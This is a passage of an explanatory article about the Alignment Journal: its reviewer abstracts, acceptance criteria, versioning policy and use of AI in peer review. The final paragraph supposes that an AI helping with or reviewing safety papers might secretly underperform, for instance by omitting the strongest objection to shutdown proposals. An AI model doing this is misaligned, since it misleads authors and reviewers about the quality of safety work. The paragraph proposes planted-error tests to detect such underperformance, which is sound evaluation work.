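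The other two examples are also frank. An anonymous reviewer calls one result a fairly straightforward extension of what people already knew, though still useful. Rif A. Saurous writes that another paper does not explain why its most striking effect occurs. The founders chose these examples to show the format at its best, so the average reviewer abstract may be less helpful.

The format also gives people some credit for explaining other researchers' work. Olah and Carter said such explanations rarely earn credit. Herrmann, for example, signed the abstract, so a future employer can see who wrote it.

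### Which ideas could pass review

When the founders announced the journal, one researcher asked whether it would publish very speculative philosophy, including ideas that were not yet clear even to their author. A founder replied that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal, but that there was no point in starting one that excluded the work that mattered.

The Alignment Journal later settled on three main criteria: papers must be correct, improve our understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. It accepts philosophy if the paper makes a claim as definite as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Its editors reject position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys that do not synthesise their material in depth.

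Some earlier contributions to alignment research would fit these rules well. The editors say they want more counterexamples to claimed guarantees, such as the coin-and-arm argument. They also welcome failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. MIRI's failed attempts to repair utility indifference could have appeared in such a journal years before MIRI wrote them up.

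Half-formed ideas would be harder to publish in a reviewed venue. A reviewer who took seriously Slepnev's warning about his first post on cooperating programs would have had to reject the post, yet its idea led to a theorem. Editors might well have declined Soares's "sharp left turn" post as a position essay. Authors would still need somewhere else to develop such ideas before submitting them.

Review should help most once an idea is clear enough for a specialist to test. The journal's editors require authors to state serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary, and they accept good synthesis even without new results. But the published accounts of ILIAD and ODYSSEY do not cover how much reviewing improved the papers, so this benefit is still mostly unproven.

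A paper in the journal will also be easier to list on a CV than a forum post, because it will have a permanent identifier and a recognised place of publication. Unlike the Proceedings, however, the journal does not let authors publish the same paper elsewhere, though it encourages them to post preprints. A junior researcher must therefore decide whether to risk a good paper on a journal with no reputation yet. The journal has tried to reassure them by recruiting well-known editors and advisers, including professors at MIT and Stanford, ARC's founder Paul Christiano, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

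### Changing a paper after publication

In 2025 the organisers of the Proceedings of ILIAD were considering two ideas for a future journal. The first would let authors update a "living" paper almost instantly, while the reviewed version stayed online with a label. The second would let editors order a re-review if someone later found a problem, or if the paper turned out more important than it first seemed.

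The journal has since decided to publish a fixed final version of each paper. This avoids the need to check the reviewer abstract after every important change, as a living paper would require. Thornley's shutdown proposal, for example, had reached its fourth version by July 2026. If a reviewer had assessed the first version, readers of the fourth would not know which criticisms still applied.

Re-review would be more useful, because the best objection to a conceptual argument may take years to appear. The journal welcomes refutations of published results, but a refutation is a separate paper, and someone who reads only the original may never hear of it. An editor could leave the original text unchanged and pay a reviewer a few hundred dollars to add a dated paragraph to the paper's reviewer abstract, with a link to the refutation.

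### AI on both sides of the review

LessWrong makes its users label text written by AI. The Alignment Journal's draft policy is more permissive. Authors, reviewers and editors may use AI as they like, but they are responsible for everything they submit, including a language model's mistakes. Reviewers must tick a box to disclose their use of AI, and everyone in that paper's discussion can see the answer.

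The founders also want to give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, costing about $30. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reports, so that it would not influence their first opinion. Another group uses AI much more extensively in *Mirror*, a journal of research on language models that language models carry out and write up.

The best evidence on AI reviewing comes from a conference, AAAI-26. Its organisers gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review without a score. This took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. The Alignment Journal reports that the organisers received 5,834 survey responses, in which respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The AI reviews' biggest advantage was in finding technical errors. Their most common weakness, according to written comments, was poor judgement about whether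 a paper was new or important. Nearly half of the reviewers said the AI had missed things that people would catch, and only 13.8 percent said it had changed their evaluation.

People who liked or disliked the AI reviews may have been especially likely to respond, and models have improved since. But reviewing conceptual papers depends heavily on the kind of judgement that respondents found weakest in the AI reviews. An AI reviewer may be very good at noticing that a proof omits a condition but much worse at deciding whether a definition of usefulness is the right one.

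Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu have proposed using AI to arbitrate disputes between authors and reviewers, with each side trying to convince the AI system instead of the other. They argue that judging a dispute is easier than writing a review, because both sides supply their best arguments. The journal's founders find the idea interesting, but think it would work better for disputes about facts than about a paper's importance.

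AI also makes it easier to write papers. The journal's founders do not expect a flood of weak papers at first, but think it may become a bigger problem as the journal grows. Because the journal pays its reviewers, a hundred weak papers that got past the editors would cost $300,000 to review, at $3,000 each. The founders therefore plan to use AI to look for obvious errors before an editor sends a paper to reviewers.

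An AI system that helps with a safety paper might also secretly do worse work than it could. If it left the strongest objection out of a survey of shutdown proposals, a reviewer might not notice, or might blame the author. An AI reviewer could do the same. Editors could test for this by adapting a method from AAAI-26, whose researchers planted errors in 120 accepted papers and counted how many their system found. They could plant similar errors in safety papers and other papers, then check whether the AI reviewer misses more in the safety papers.
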